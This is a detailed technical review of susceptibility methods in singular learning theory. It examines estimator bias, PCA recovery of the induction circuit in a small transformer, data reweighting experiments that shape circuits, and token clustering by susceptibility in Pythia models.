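where Σ_i is an ordinary sum and b_i is the curvature of the token's loss in direction i. The Gaussian term keeps the formula finite even where a_i = 0, but such directions contribute nothing. If a change to the head leaves the average loss alone, the susceptibility does not register its effect on the token. The factor multiplying b_i is largest at a_i = γ/nβ, which is 10 at the settings above, so the choice of γ and nβ partly determines which directions of the head count.

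The gradient is absent from this formula only because of its assumptions. Suppose first that the checkpoint is not quite a minimum and the average loss has a small slope c in the one-weight example. The centre of the posterior is then no longer at w*, and the main new term in χ is

−γcgs⁴.

With c = 0.1, g = 1 and b = 6, this is −2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times the curvature term. A slight slope can therefore make the susceptibility mostly a product of two gradients, which is close to what some gradient-based attribution methods measure. This may be common, because it is hard to confirm that a real checkpoint is a minimum.

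The gradient also returns if the average loss has a third derivative t. To first order in t, χ gains

−tgs⁴(½ − nβas²),

or −tgs⁴/3 at these settings. The term contains s⁴, just as the curvature term does, so sampling closer to the checkpoint does not make it negligible by comparison. In a singular model some directions have no curvature at all, and there the higher derivatives are all that is left.

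### What the published estimator computes

To estimate a susceptibility, Baker and colleagues replace the expected loss L with the loss L_n on a batch of data and the posterior averages with averages over SGLD draws. The formula in their main text is an ordinary sample covariance from a single set of draws. The formula they give for their code, in an appendix, uses two sets. Write K = L_n(w) − L_n(w*) for the excess loss, E_C for an average over draws in which only the head's weights move, and E_all for an average over draws in which all the weights move. Then

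χ̂_C(x, y) = −E_C[K(ℓ_xy − L_n)] + E_C[K] · E_all[ℓ_xy − L_n].

This is not a covariance, because the two averages of the token's loss come from different distributions. Adding and subtracting E_C[K] · E_C[ℓ_xy − L_n] shows what the difference amounts to:

χ̂_C(x, y) = −Cov_C(K, ℓ_xy − L_n) + E_C[K] · (E_all[ℓ_xy − L_n] − E_C[ℓ_xy − L_n]).

The covariance is the quantity in the worked example. The added part contains E_all[ℓ_xy − L_n], which has one value per token and is the same for every head. Each head only multiplies these values by its own average excess loss, so all sixteen heads share a token profile that reflects how fragile each prediction is when the weights of the entire network vary. This follows algebraically from the published formula, but Baker and colleagues do not discuss it or report the size of the added part.

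The two sets of draws follow from taking the Dirac delta literally. The average of f_C over the full posterior is ρE_C[K], where ρ is the posterior density of the other weights at their trained values. A shift in the data changes both E_C[K] and ρ, so the derivative includes both effects. Apart from a constant factor ρ, the result is exactly the formula in the appendix. The code therefore matches the definition, but under this reading the definition also depends on how likely the other weights are to stay at their trained values, which has little to do with the head.

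The added part could be large. If the earlier example with a = 2 and b = 6 also has N other weights outside the head with the same two curvatures, the added part is positive and N/2 times the size of the covariance. With N = 100 it is +1.5 × 10⁻³, compared with −3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the covariance, so a token that depends heavily on the head comes out as suppressed. In a real network b − a would be positive in some directions and negative in others, and much of the sum would cancel. What remains could still be large, because about 99% of the small transformer's weights lie outside any given head.

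Standardising does not remove the shared profile, because the profile differs from token to token. Predictions that are easily damaged by changes anywhere in the network would tend to look suppressed by every head, which may contribute to the nearly uniform first principal component of the response matrix. Using the head's own draws for both averages fixes this and requires no new sampling.

One of Baker and colleagues' checks cannot settle the matter, because both of the calculations it compares use the two-sample formula. For whole datasets they mixed in only 10% of the new data, which multiplies the susceptibility by 0.1, so averages of the per-token values should be ten times the dataset values. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96, which is good evidence that the two calculations agree with each other.

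### Later estimators

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, later defined estimators for a general class of observables and proved that they are consistent and asymptotically unbiased as the amount of data grows. The formula for single heads, however, has not clearly changed. Wang and Murfet kept the observable with the Dirac delta and refer to Baker and colleagues for the details of estimation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which computes per-token susceptibilities for larger language models, refers to the same paper. The shared profile may therefore be present in later results on heads too.

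It does not arise when the observable is the loss of the whole network on some dataset, because all the weights then move in both averages. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used observables of this kind with an ordinary covariance over one set of draws. They studied a 9-billion-weight reward model, a network trained to score a chatbot's answers. They caution that the estimator's bias on finite data is not well understood. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also uses an ordinary covariance, with three precautions: a burn-in period before the first measurement, evaluation data independent of the data that drive the sampler, and standard errors from independent chains.

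### Settings and cost

For whole datasets, Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws for each head, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 64 texts. They did this at 29 checkpoints, which took ten A100 processors about 20 hours each. For per-token values, they used 100 draws per chain and batches of 16 at a single checkpoint.

They estimate the cost of one checkpoint as roughly

mS(T + kF),

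where m is the number of components, S the number of draws (around 100), T the cost of a training step, k the number of datasets and F the cost of evaluating the loss once. Each head needs its own sampling run, so the cost grows in proportion to m. For the public language models Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, which have 384 attention heads each, the cost of one checkpoint was around $2,000 and $5,000.

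Whole-network observables avoid the factor m because they can all share one sampling run. Wang, Donoway and Murfet still needed about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, which are much faster than A100s, to sample their reward model and evaluate its loss on 74,508 training examples. The resulting susceptibilities relate those examples to the model's performance on a benchmark but do not distinguish between heads.

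## Whether susceptibilities recover the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues developed susceptibilities for single heads to find structure inside a network. The main result of their ICLR 2026 paper comes from a test on the small transformer. They put the susceptibilities of all the heads into a table, analysed it without using the heads' labels, and checked whether the induction circuit stood out.

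### The response matrix and its components

Baker and colleagues arrange the susceptibilities in a table they call a response matrix. Each row is one token in one context, each column is one head, and each entry is that head's per-token susceptibility near the end of training. The matrix has 260,000 rows, from 20,000 randomly chosen tokens in each of the thirteen subsets of the Pile. They analysed the two layers separately, so each matrix has eight columns.

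Principal component analysis (PCA) rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler ones. After standardising each column, one writes the table X as

X = s₁v₁ᵀ + s₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₈v₈ᵀ.

Each v is a list of eight numbers called loadings, one per head. Each s is a list of scores, one per token. If a token has a score of −2 on a component, that component adds −1 to the token's value for a head whose loading is 0.5, and +0.4 for a head whose loading is −0.2. The first component accounts for as much of the variance in the table as possible. The second accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, provided its loadings are orthogonal to those of the first, which means that multiplying the two lists head by head and adding up the products gives zero. Reversing the signs of both s and v leaves their product unchanged, so the overall sign of a component is arbitrary.

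Baker and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using PCA. Suppose the data consist of patterns, and each head responds to each pattern with a certain strength. The response matrix is then the product of a table of how much of each pattern the data contain and a table of those strengths. PCA is one way to guess the two tables from their product, but many other pairs have the same product, and nothing about a trained network requires its circuits to have orthogonal loadings.

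To interpret a component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fitted each of six patterns. The patterns were word starts, word middles, word ends, spacing, right delimiters (closing brackets and tokens such as ");") and induction patterns. For this count, they defined induction patterns more strictly, excluding pairs that contain very common tokens such as "the" or a comma.

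| Component | Variance explained, layer 0 | Variance explained, layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

### What the components contain

The first component has nearly the same loading on every head. If the loadings were exactly equal, its share of the variance would be (1 + 7r)/8, where r is the average correlation between two heads. Solving for r gives 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Most of the variance in the table therefore comes from a response that all the heads share. *Towards Spectroscopy* reports a smaller share for the first component, 71%, in Pythia-14M, a public language model about four times the size.

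Word endings, right delimiters and induction patterns mostly have positive scores on this component, while spaces and the starts of words mostly have negative ones. Baker and colleagues interpret this split as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words, which is also one of the first problems human infants have to solve. They found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss. This counts against the simplest form of another explanation, that the component only tracks how predictable a token is, since the end of a word is usually easier to guess than the beginning. The token profile that their estimator shares among all heads may also contribute to the split.

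The second component is the one that matters for the induction circuit. Its loadings are positive on heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and on 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative on all the others. Its most extreme scores are negative for induction patterns and positive for word endings. Multiplying the signs gives the following contributions to the susceptibilities, in Baker and colleagues' vocabulary:

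| Heads | Induction patterns | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Negative ("expresses") | Positive ("suppresses") |
| All other heads | Positive ("suppresses") | Negative ("expresses") |

They base their statement that the method "finds the induction circuit" on this. The split exactly matches their list of the circuit's members, including the doubtful 0:5.

This opposition is small. Suppose the two induction heads in layer 1 share a positive loading on the second component and the six multigram heads share a negative one. Orthogonality to a uniform first component then fixes the loadings at 0.61 and −0.20. Because the second component explains only 0.39% of the variance, a token one standard deviation from the average on it shifts an induction head's standardised value by about 0.11 and a multigram head's by about 0.04 in the opposite direction. One standard deviation on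 the first component shifts every head by about 1.

Induction patterns tend to have positive scores on the first component. If a token in such a pattern scores half a standard deviation above average on that component, an induction head's total becomes negative only when the token scores more than four standard deviations below average on the second. The induction heads therefore "express" most induction patterns only relative to the other heads. Wang and Murfet later found that the average raw susceptibility to induction patterns was positive for every head and differed only in size.

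The third component is less convincing. In both layers its extreme scores include many right delimiters, and five heads load positively on it, including the three bracket heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. Five heads picked at random from the sixteen would include all three about one time in 56. But the five also include head 1:4, whose role in bracket matching is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that its phrases, such as a web address that opens with "://" and continues to a later slash, might count as a loose kind of bracketing. The third component is also barely larger than the ones after it. In layer 1, the six components after the second explain 0.47% of the variance in total, or 0.08% each on average. The third explains 0.11%, while the second explains five times that average.

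### Other networks and other moments in training

Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more networks with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues had already labelled the heads of these networks in their 2024 paper.

| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Second | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Third | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
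| Fourth | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

They report that in all four networks, the heads with positive loadings on the second component are the heads of the induction circuit. This is the best evidence in the paper, because different heads play the circuit's roles in different networks and the component still identifies them. On the original network, they also drew the 20,000 tokens per dataset ten times and found that the loadings changed little. This tests whether the result depends on the choice of tokens, but not whether it depends on the sampler's random path.

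A separate analysis used whole datasets instead of single tokens. Each row was one dataset at one of 29 checkpoints, and the columns were all sixteen heads. The first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance.

| Component | Strong positive loadings | Strong negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| First | All heads, about equally | None |
| Second | 0:1 | 1:0 to 1:5 |
| Third | 0:0, 0:5 | 0:2, 0:7, 1:6, 1:7 |

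This analysis agrees with the per-token result in layer 1, where the second component again separates the multigram heads from the induction heads. Baker and colleagues describe the agreement as broad, but this analysis alone gives little reason to group the five heads of the induction circuit. Previous-token head 0:1 is prominent in the second component, while the two induction heads are prominent in the third, where current-token head 0:5 has the opposite sign to theirs. Head 0:4 is not prominent in either component.

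### How strong the match is

The heads were labelled first, which rules out the most obvious kind of circularity, but the researchers chose the component and its interpretation afterwards. They could choose from several components and, in the full analysis, nine token patterns, and they had no written prediction that the induction circuit would appear in the second component. If they chose that component using only the original network, the other three networks were a real test of it.

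The mixed signs in the second component are no evidence for Baker and colleagues' claim that the heads other than the induction heads, including the multigram heads, suppress induction patterns. Because the first component is nearly uniform, the loadings of the second must add up to nearly zero, so some are positive and others negative. Suppose the two induction heads respond to some token with −1 and the six other heads don't respond. The average response is −0.25. After subtracting it, the induction heads are at −0.75 and the others at +0.25, so the six heads that didn't respond now appear to suppress the token. The second component would therefore look much the same if only the induction heads had a special response.

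One can still ask how often a component would produce the right split by luck. Eight signs can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Orthogonality excludes the two in which all signs agree, and the remaining 254 form 127 distinct splits because the overall sign is arbitrary. If these splits were equally likely, the second component would match the labels in a given layer about one time in 127, and in both layers one time in 16,129.

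This calculation assumes that all splits are equally likely, that only one component counts, and that only one split is correct. Each assumption makes the match look more surprising than it is. Accepting the same split in either the second or the third component roughly doubles the chance for a layer, as does accepting layer 0 both with and without head 0:5. The loadings of a real table are also not independent coin flips, since a component often singles out one or two columns that differ from the rest. It is fairer to fix the group's size and calculate only the chance that it contains the right heads. That chance is 1 in 28 for two induction heads out of eight, and 1 in 56 for the three layer-0 heads of the original network.

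Even on these terms, luck cannot explain the result in all four networks. The chance of picking the right induction heads every time is 1/28 × 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/28, or about one in 50,000, and the corresponding chance for layer 0 is about one in 2.5 million. But ruling out luck is a weak test, because the induction heads behave differently from the rest of layer 1, so many quantities that vary from head to head might distinguish them.

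The refined learning coefficient, one such quantity, had already separated the two induction heads from the others in layer 1, so susceptibilities add nothing to the sorting there. They do better in layer 0, where the refined coefficients put 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 together only with a favourable choice of clustering method. They also need just one checkpoint, whereas the refined coefficients needed curves over all of training. The most useful addition is the list of tokens that comes with each component. A cluster of learning curves shows which heads developed alike but not what they do, whereas the second component comes with examples of induction patterns.

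Each layer has its own second component, and Baker and colleagues connected the two because both have induction patterns at one end. Wang and Murfet strengthen this connection by reporting that a joint analysis of all sixteen heads also separates the induction heads and their layer-0 partners from the rest. But that separation depends on standardising each head first. In the raw table, the second component mainly separates the layers, with layer-0 heads loading positively and layer-1 heads negatively.

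### Changing the circuit by changing the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet ran an experiment whose failure would have been easier to see. If the second component links induction patterns to the induction circuit, then giving the tokens in those patterns more or less weight in training should change how the circuit forms.

They get the weights by running the linear response backwards. Let χ be the response matrix with heads as rows and tokens as columns. A small change dh in the weights of the tokens changes the heads' posterior averages by

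dμ = χ dh,

leaving out a constant factor. To reach a desired change dμ, one solves for dh. There are far more tokens than heads, so many solutions exist, and the pseudoinverse χ† picks the smallest:

dh = χ† dμ.

Suppose there are two heads, A and B, and three tokens. Both heads have susceptibility 2 to the first token and 0 to the third. For the second token, A has susceptibility 1 and B has −1. To raise A by 0.1 and lower B by 0.1, the solution adds 0.1 to the weight of the second token and leaves the others alone, because changing the first token's weight would move both heads the same way and changing the third's would move neither.

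In general, the response matrix is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, one for each component, where u contains the heads' loadings, v the tokens' scores scaled to unit length, and σ the strength of the component. If the desired change is along u₂, the solution is

dh = v₂/σ₂.

To produce a change along the second component, one reweights each token in proportion to its score on that component. In the sixteen-head analysis of the original network, the first component explained 95.75% of the variance and the second 2.24%. σ₁ is therefore about 6.5 times σ₂, so a change along the second component needs a change in the data about 6.5 times as large as the same change along the first.

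The experiment followed this formula only loosely. Wang and Murfet used the original, fully trained network to score tokens from the training data. They then trained new networks from random starting weights and multiplied each token's loss by a factor based on its score. The factor was 1 for scores above 0 and, depending on the experiment, 0, 1, 2 or 4 for scores below −2, with a gradual change in between. The formula would also have changed the factor for word endings, at the positive end of the component, but the experiment left it at 1. The theory does not cover such large changes, or networks that start far from the trained weights at which the researchers measured the susceptibilities.

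They trained four networks at each weight, sixteen in all. Scoring the tokens took so much computation that they scored only enough data for about 4,000 steps and repeated it until about step 20,000. Even so, the scoring took 7.7 billion forward passes, about 500 times the computation needed to train the network once.

The result was measured with two attention scores, a prefix-matching score for induction heads and a previous-token score. Both come from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The scores resemble the measurements that first identified the heads, and neither uses susceptibilities.

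| Weight on the most negative tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier and attend more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier and attend more strongly; often three | 2.16% |

The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Wang and Murfet plot the change in timing but do not give it as a number of steps. They say that the weight of 0 delays or prevents the circuit. Training stopped at step 20,000, and they tested no weights between 0 and 1 at the negative end, so the experiment cannot show whether the circuit was prevented or only delayed for a long time.

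The second component's share of the variance, in the last column of the table, fell clearly when the induction circuit failed to form, but it doesn't measure how strong the circuit is. The networks with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, yet in the one that Wang and Murfet analysed, the component explained less of the variance than in the baseline network.

The networks with a weight of 1 control well for the repeated data and the shorter training. Wang and Murfet also checked for side effects and found that, on the original data, the baseline network had the lowest loss and the network with a weight of 0 had the highest. For most weights, the loss curves diverged at about the time the circuit normally forms. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and left delimiters, so the intervention affected more than one circuit.

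This is stronger evidence than a matching loading because the researchers fixed the token weights before training the new networks, predicted a direction, and checked the outcome with a different kind of measurement. It also partly answers an objection. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled weights, with no repeated training runs to show whether the response is reproducible. The four networks at each weight provide such repeats, although they were trained from scratch rather than from the checkpoint that Wang and Murfet measured.

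However, the experiment tests only the component's scores on tokens. Wang and Murfet used the loadings on heads to choose the component, but did not use them after that. Any method that gives strongly negative scores to repeated rare pairs should have much the same effect, even if it contains no information about heads.

### Whether a simpler rule does as well

A short program can find repeated pairs by searching the text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained models with a billion weights on the Pile and removed from the loss every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token. For example, if "urs" had already followed "D" once in the text, its later appearances after "D" did not count toward the loss. This removed 31.7% of the tokens.

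By the end of training, the model trained with the rule was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, compared with only one in the model trained with the rule. A control model was trained with the same number of tokens dropped from the loss at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5%, and the model trained with the rule with 13.3%.

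So weakening the induction circuit does not require susceptibilities. The random control, which Wang and Murfet's experiment lacks, shows that the choice of tokens caused the weakening, at least in the larger model. The two studies differ too much in model size and in the tokens they removed to say which method suppresses the circuit more. Şahin and colleagues did not test whether giving repeated pairs extra weight, using a text search to find them, would speed up the circuit's formation as well as the susceptibility scores did, though there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

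Wang and Murfet chose the second component because they recognised the induction circuit in it, so their experiment does not show that PCA can find an unknown circuit along with the data it depends on. If it could, that would be an advantage over a text search, which works only because people already know what induction heads do. A direct test would train small networks with four sets of token weights that have the same overall distribution: one from the second component, one from a text search, one from the rise in loss when the induction heads are ablated, and one at random.

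Susceptibilities have outperformed a simple rule in a different setting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used them to reweight the training data of their 9-billion-parameter reward model, which was biased towards long and heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it pointed to the right one, while overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting by answer length alone overcorrected the bias and hurt performance on a second benchmark much more. However, length is only a rough proxy for the bias, whereas a text search comes very close to the definition of an induction pattern.

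### Choosing between two solutions

Wang and Murfet's other experiment examines which of two algorithms a network learns, rather than individual heads. The task, which comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data omit every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The omitted sequences show which rule it learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

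Both rules reach the same loss on the training data, so in the Bayesian account the posterior prefers the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet wanted to change the difference between the two coefficients. They used whole-network susceptibilities, one for a network that checks nesting (χᴺ) and one for a network that counts (χᴱ), and asked for a data change that lowers the first network's coefficient and raises the second's. If the two lists of susceptibilities are orthogonal and equally long, the formula reduces to

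dh ∝ χᴱ − χᴺ.

An example then gets more weight the more its susceptibility in the counting network exceeds its susceptibility in the nesting network.

To find examples with a large gap, Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, and compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. The sequences at one extreme were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The clearest group at the other extreme was "almost equal" sequences, in which the two counts differ by two and closing parentheses tend to be ahead of opening ones for most of the sequence. Some correctly nested sequences were slightly more extreme than these, but Wang and Murfet could not interpret them and set them aside. They then generated thousands of new "almost nested"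 and "almost equal" sequences, replaced ordinary incorrect examples with each kind, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Higher accuracy means that more networks check nesting. With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The opposite shift, toward checking nesting, was weaker. Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of both shifts. The two datasets are also partial controls for each other, because each adds incorrect sequences whose counts are off by exactly two. A general effect of near misses therefore cannot explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

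The explanation based on learning coefficients was less well supported. Before retraining, Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients of 15 existing networks on the new data. As predicted, the "almost nested" data raised the coefficients of networks that check nesting and hardly changed those of networks that count. The "almost equal" data was predicted to raise the coefficients of the counting networks, but it lowered them for all the networks. The gap between the two groups still moved in the intended direction, but only because the coefficients fell most for networks that check nesting.

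Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason is that the sign of a susceptibility does not predict the sign of the change in the learning coefficient, even for a very small change in the data. They take a positive susceptibility to mean that extra weight on an example raises the coefficient. But the susceptibility tracks the excess loss on the original data, while they measured the coefficients on the new data. These two quantities moved in opposite directions in the one-weight example, and something similar may happen here. Repeating the measurement with only a few hundred added sequences would help decide between the two explanations.

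## Maps and clusters of tokens by susceptibility

Linking a principal component to the induction circuit required researchers to recognise a pattern they already knew. Two later studies by the same group first place tokens with similar susceptibilities together, then look for what those tokens have in common.

Groups found this way can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: the tokens follow a recognisable pattern, the group reflects a mechanism in the network, and the group matches a circuit known from other evidence. A group of commas from lists of email addresses, for example, supports the first claim but not necessarily the second, because their text is so similar that almost any measurement would group them, however the network processes them.

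### A map of the small transformer

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of response matrix for the small transformer, with one column for each of the sixteen heads, so each token is a point in sixteen-dimensional space. They plotted these points in three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method for visualizing high-dimensional data.

1. For each token, find the 45 tokens with the most similar rows.
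2. Link the token to these neighbours, more strongly the closer they are.
3. Place all the tokens in three dimensions and adjust their positions until strongly linked tokens lie close together and the others lie apart.

UMAP receives only the susceptibilities, without the text or any labels. The researchers then coloured each point by one of eight patterns, such as word endings, numbers or induction patterns. The map shows fairly reliably which tokens have similar susceptibilities, but distances between far-apart groups mean little.

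The published maps cover four checkpoints. At the end of training, the map is a long, thin body with coloured stripes, called the "rainbow serpent". Its length comes from the response that all the heads share.

| Step | What the map looks like |
|---|---|
| 900 | Thin body with the colours mostly mixed |
| 9,000 | Colours still largely mixed; a group of spaces has broken away |
| 17,500 | Thicker body, with induction tokens on one side and word endings on the other; the spaces have rejoined it at one end |
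| 49,900 | Clear stripes; the spaces form a fin that touches the body in two places |

Induction tokens therefore separate from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the attention scores of the induction heads rise. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%. The average susceptibility to induction patterns started to change earlier, around step 2,000, and began to change quickly sometime before step 10,000. The maps agree with the known history of the circuit, but four maps are too few to date the circuit's formation more precisely than the attention scores do.

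To rule out shapes that UMAP itself had created, Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack the points, which made little difference. The separation of induction tokens is visible without UMAP, in a plot of the first three principal components. The fin is not visible there, so the evidence that it is real comes mainly from the repeated maps and from averages of the susceptibilities themselves.

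Maps of the three other training runs look much the same. All three have a fin, but the spaces separated from the body in only one. This similarity is not very surprising, because the distance between two rows does not depend on the order of the columns. Two networks that use different heads for the same job can therefore produce the same map. The maps would also be similar if they mostly reflected which texts resemble each other.

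### The spacing fin

The maps revealed only one new structure, the fin. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code or tables. Tokens further out on the fin have more spaces before them, up to several hundred. Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the network has developed a structure for telling spaces apart and counting them, possibly spread over many heads, but they have no explanation of how it works.

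The network could produce such a gradient without counting. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the last 20 tokens. After five spaces in a row, a quarter of its attention is on spaces, and after ten, half is. Its output would change steadily with the length of the run, and the susceptibilities could change with it. An experiment could test for counting by checking whether the network predicts the end of a run better when the correct length is fixed, as it often is in indented code.

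The fin also depends on the tokenizer, which splits a long gap into single spaces. The Pythia models have separate tokens for gaps of up to 24 spaces. In the smallest Pythia model, the researchers later found separate clusters for indentations of 4, 8, 16 and 24 spaces. Wang and Murfet changed the training data to stunt the fin and to grow a similar one for brackets. The fin therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the text, but these experiments do not show what the network computes.

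### Why similar tokens should cluster

*Towards Spectroscopy*, which Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Timaeus presented at the ICML 2026 conference, offers a theory of why such groups form. Let q(y|x) be the true probability that token y follows context x, for contexts of a fixed length. These probabilities form a table with contexts as columns and next tokens as rows. The kind of decomposition that underlies PCA splits this table into a sum of simpler tables called modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of next tokens.

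The paper's example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two are equally likely after the third context, the probability of a capitalised word splits up like this:

| | First context | Second context | Third context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
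| Mode 2 | +½ | −½ | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Mode 1 is the average behaviour after a full stop, and mode 2 is the contrast between capitalised words and newlines. The third context does not contribute to mode 2 because it favours neither.

For any network, the list of a token's susceptibilities can be written as

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄, summed over pairs of modes α and β.

The propensity s_αβ(xy) is the strength of mode α in the context times the strength of mode β in the next token, so it depends only on the data. The list χ_αβ contains the heads' responses to that pair of modes, and the constant χ̄ makes the average susceptibility zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts "for similar reasons" should have similar propensities and therefore similar susceptibilities. If the network does not respond to some mode, susceptibilities do not separate tokens that differ only in that mode.

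The formula is a change of coordinates that holds for every network, including an untrained one, so it cannot show that a cluster comes from a learned mechanism. To connect a cluster with one mode, Gordon and colleagues also need the terms with α = β to dominate, and they don't dominate even in their example. For a capitalised word after the first context, the propensities with α = β are 0.71 and 0.87, and the two mixed ones have the same values. Nobody can compute the modes of real text for long contexts either, so the link between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis.

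### The clustering algorithm

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to the language model Pythia-14M. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of thirteen subsets of the Pile, or 780,000 in total, and computed 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per component.

They first standardised each column and then subtracted each row's mean. The subtraction removes the part of the response that all components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. It probably also removes much of the shared token profile that the published estimator adds. The maps of the small transformer were made without this subtraction.

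They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and used a four-step search to look for groups with low conductance. The conductance of a small group is the share of its links, weighted by strength, that lead out of the group. If its members' links have a total weight of 100, and those leading outside have a total weight of 20, the conductance is 0.2.

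1. Pick a random token and start a random walk along the links, which returns to this token with probability 0.001 at each step.
2. Rank the tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Take the top tokens in this ranking, stopping at the point where the group has the lowest conductance.
4. Discard the result if it has fewer than 20 tokens or contains almost every token the walk reached. Otherwise record it as a cluster. Set these tokens aside and start again from one that remains.

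The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens. If they do not overlap, they contain about 64% of the sample. The published procedure sets no upper limit on a cluster's conductance, so finding 510 clusters does not by itself show that the tokens are strongly clustered. Running the same search on a shuffled table would show how many clusters it finds by chance.

### What the clusters contain

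Most of the clusters are easy to describe. They include prepositions, "thus" and "therefore", the names of months, exponents in algebra problems, opening HTML tags, dollar signs that begin a formula, and the second word of "United States". A language model labeled the clusters and the researchers reviewed the labels. They also checked 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters. More than 90% of the clear cases fitted the theme in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one.

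This is good evidence that the tokens in a cluster follow a recognisable pattern. The maps of the small transformer also support this for broader patterns, although the researchers chose the eight categories for those maps in advance.

The clusters also persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for five other Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, and measured the conductance of the original clusters in each. It stayed well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. However, a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. The researchers suggest this may be because sampling is harder in larger models, distances are noisier with more components, and clusters may be less distinct in a model that responds to more modes.

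### Whether the tokens are merely alike as text

Persistence across models does not show that the clusters reflect mechanisms. If two tokens have nearly the same context and the same continuation, a change to the weights will usually affect their losses in nearly the same way, so their susceptibilities will be close in small and large models, and perhaps even in an untrained one.

*Towards Spectroscopy* has good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, which is that the clusters only sort tokens by identity. An asterisk falls into one cluster when it means multiplication and another when it marks italics. The opening bracket in "f(x)" is in a different cluster from the one in "(a)" before an answer option. Conversely, one cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign.

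But similar surrounding text could also explain these cases. The two kinds of asterisk occur in very different documents, and the five variables all follow the same symbol in computer-generated algebra problems. Grouping tokens by just the token itself, the few tokens before it and the dataset might recover many of the same clusters. Neither study compares its clusters with ones made this way or from plain text embeddings, and neither tests an untrained network.

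Gordon and colleagues report a different control, in which they set nβ to zero and repeated the analysis on the same tokens. This replaced the samples from the local posterior with Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

| | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of next tokens within a cluster (average entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
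| Variance explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |

With Gaussian noise, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Sampling from the posterior therefore adds detail, but Gaussian noise still produces more than half as many clusters. Posterior samples move the weights little in directions where the loss rises steeply, while noise with the same γ moves them further in those directions and damages the network more. The comparison therefore changes the amount of damage as well as the shape of the distribution. A fairer control would reduce the noise until both kinds of sample raised the average loss by the same amount.

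The evidence of a mechanism is better for induction patterns. The tokens in these patterns have little in common on the surface except that a rare pair occurred earlier in the text, and they separate on the map only when the circuit forms. Wang and Murfet also trained networks without these tokens, and the susceptibilities to induction patterns were about ten times smaller in those networks than in the baseline networks. They measured both on the original training distribution, so similarity of the text cannot explain the difference.

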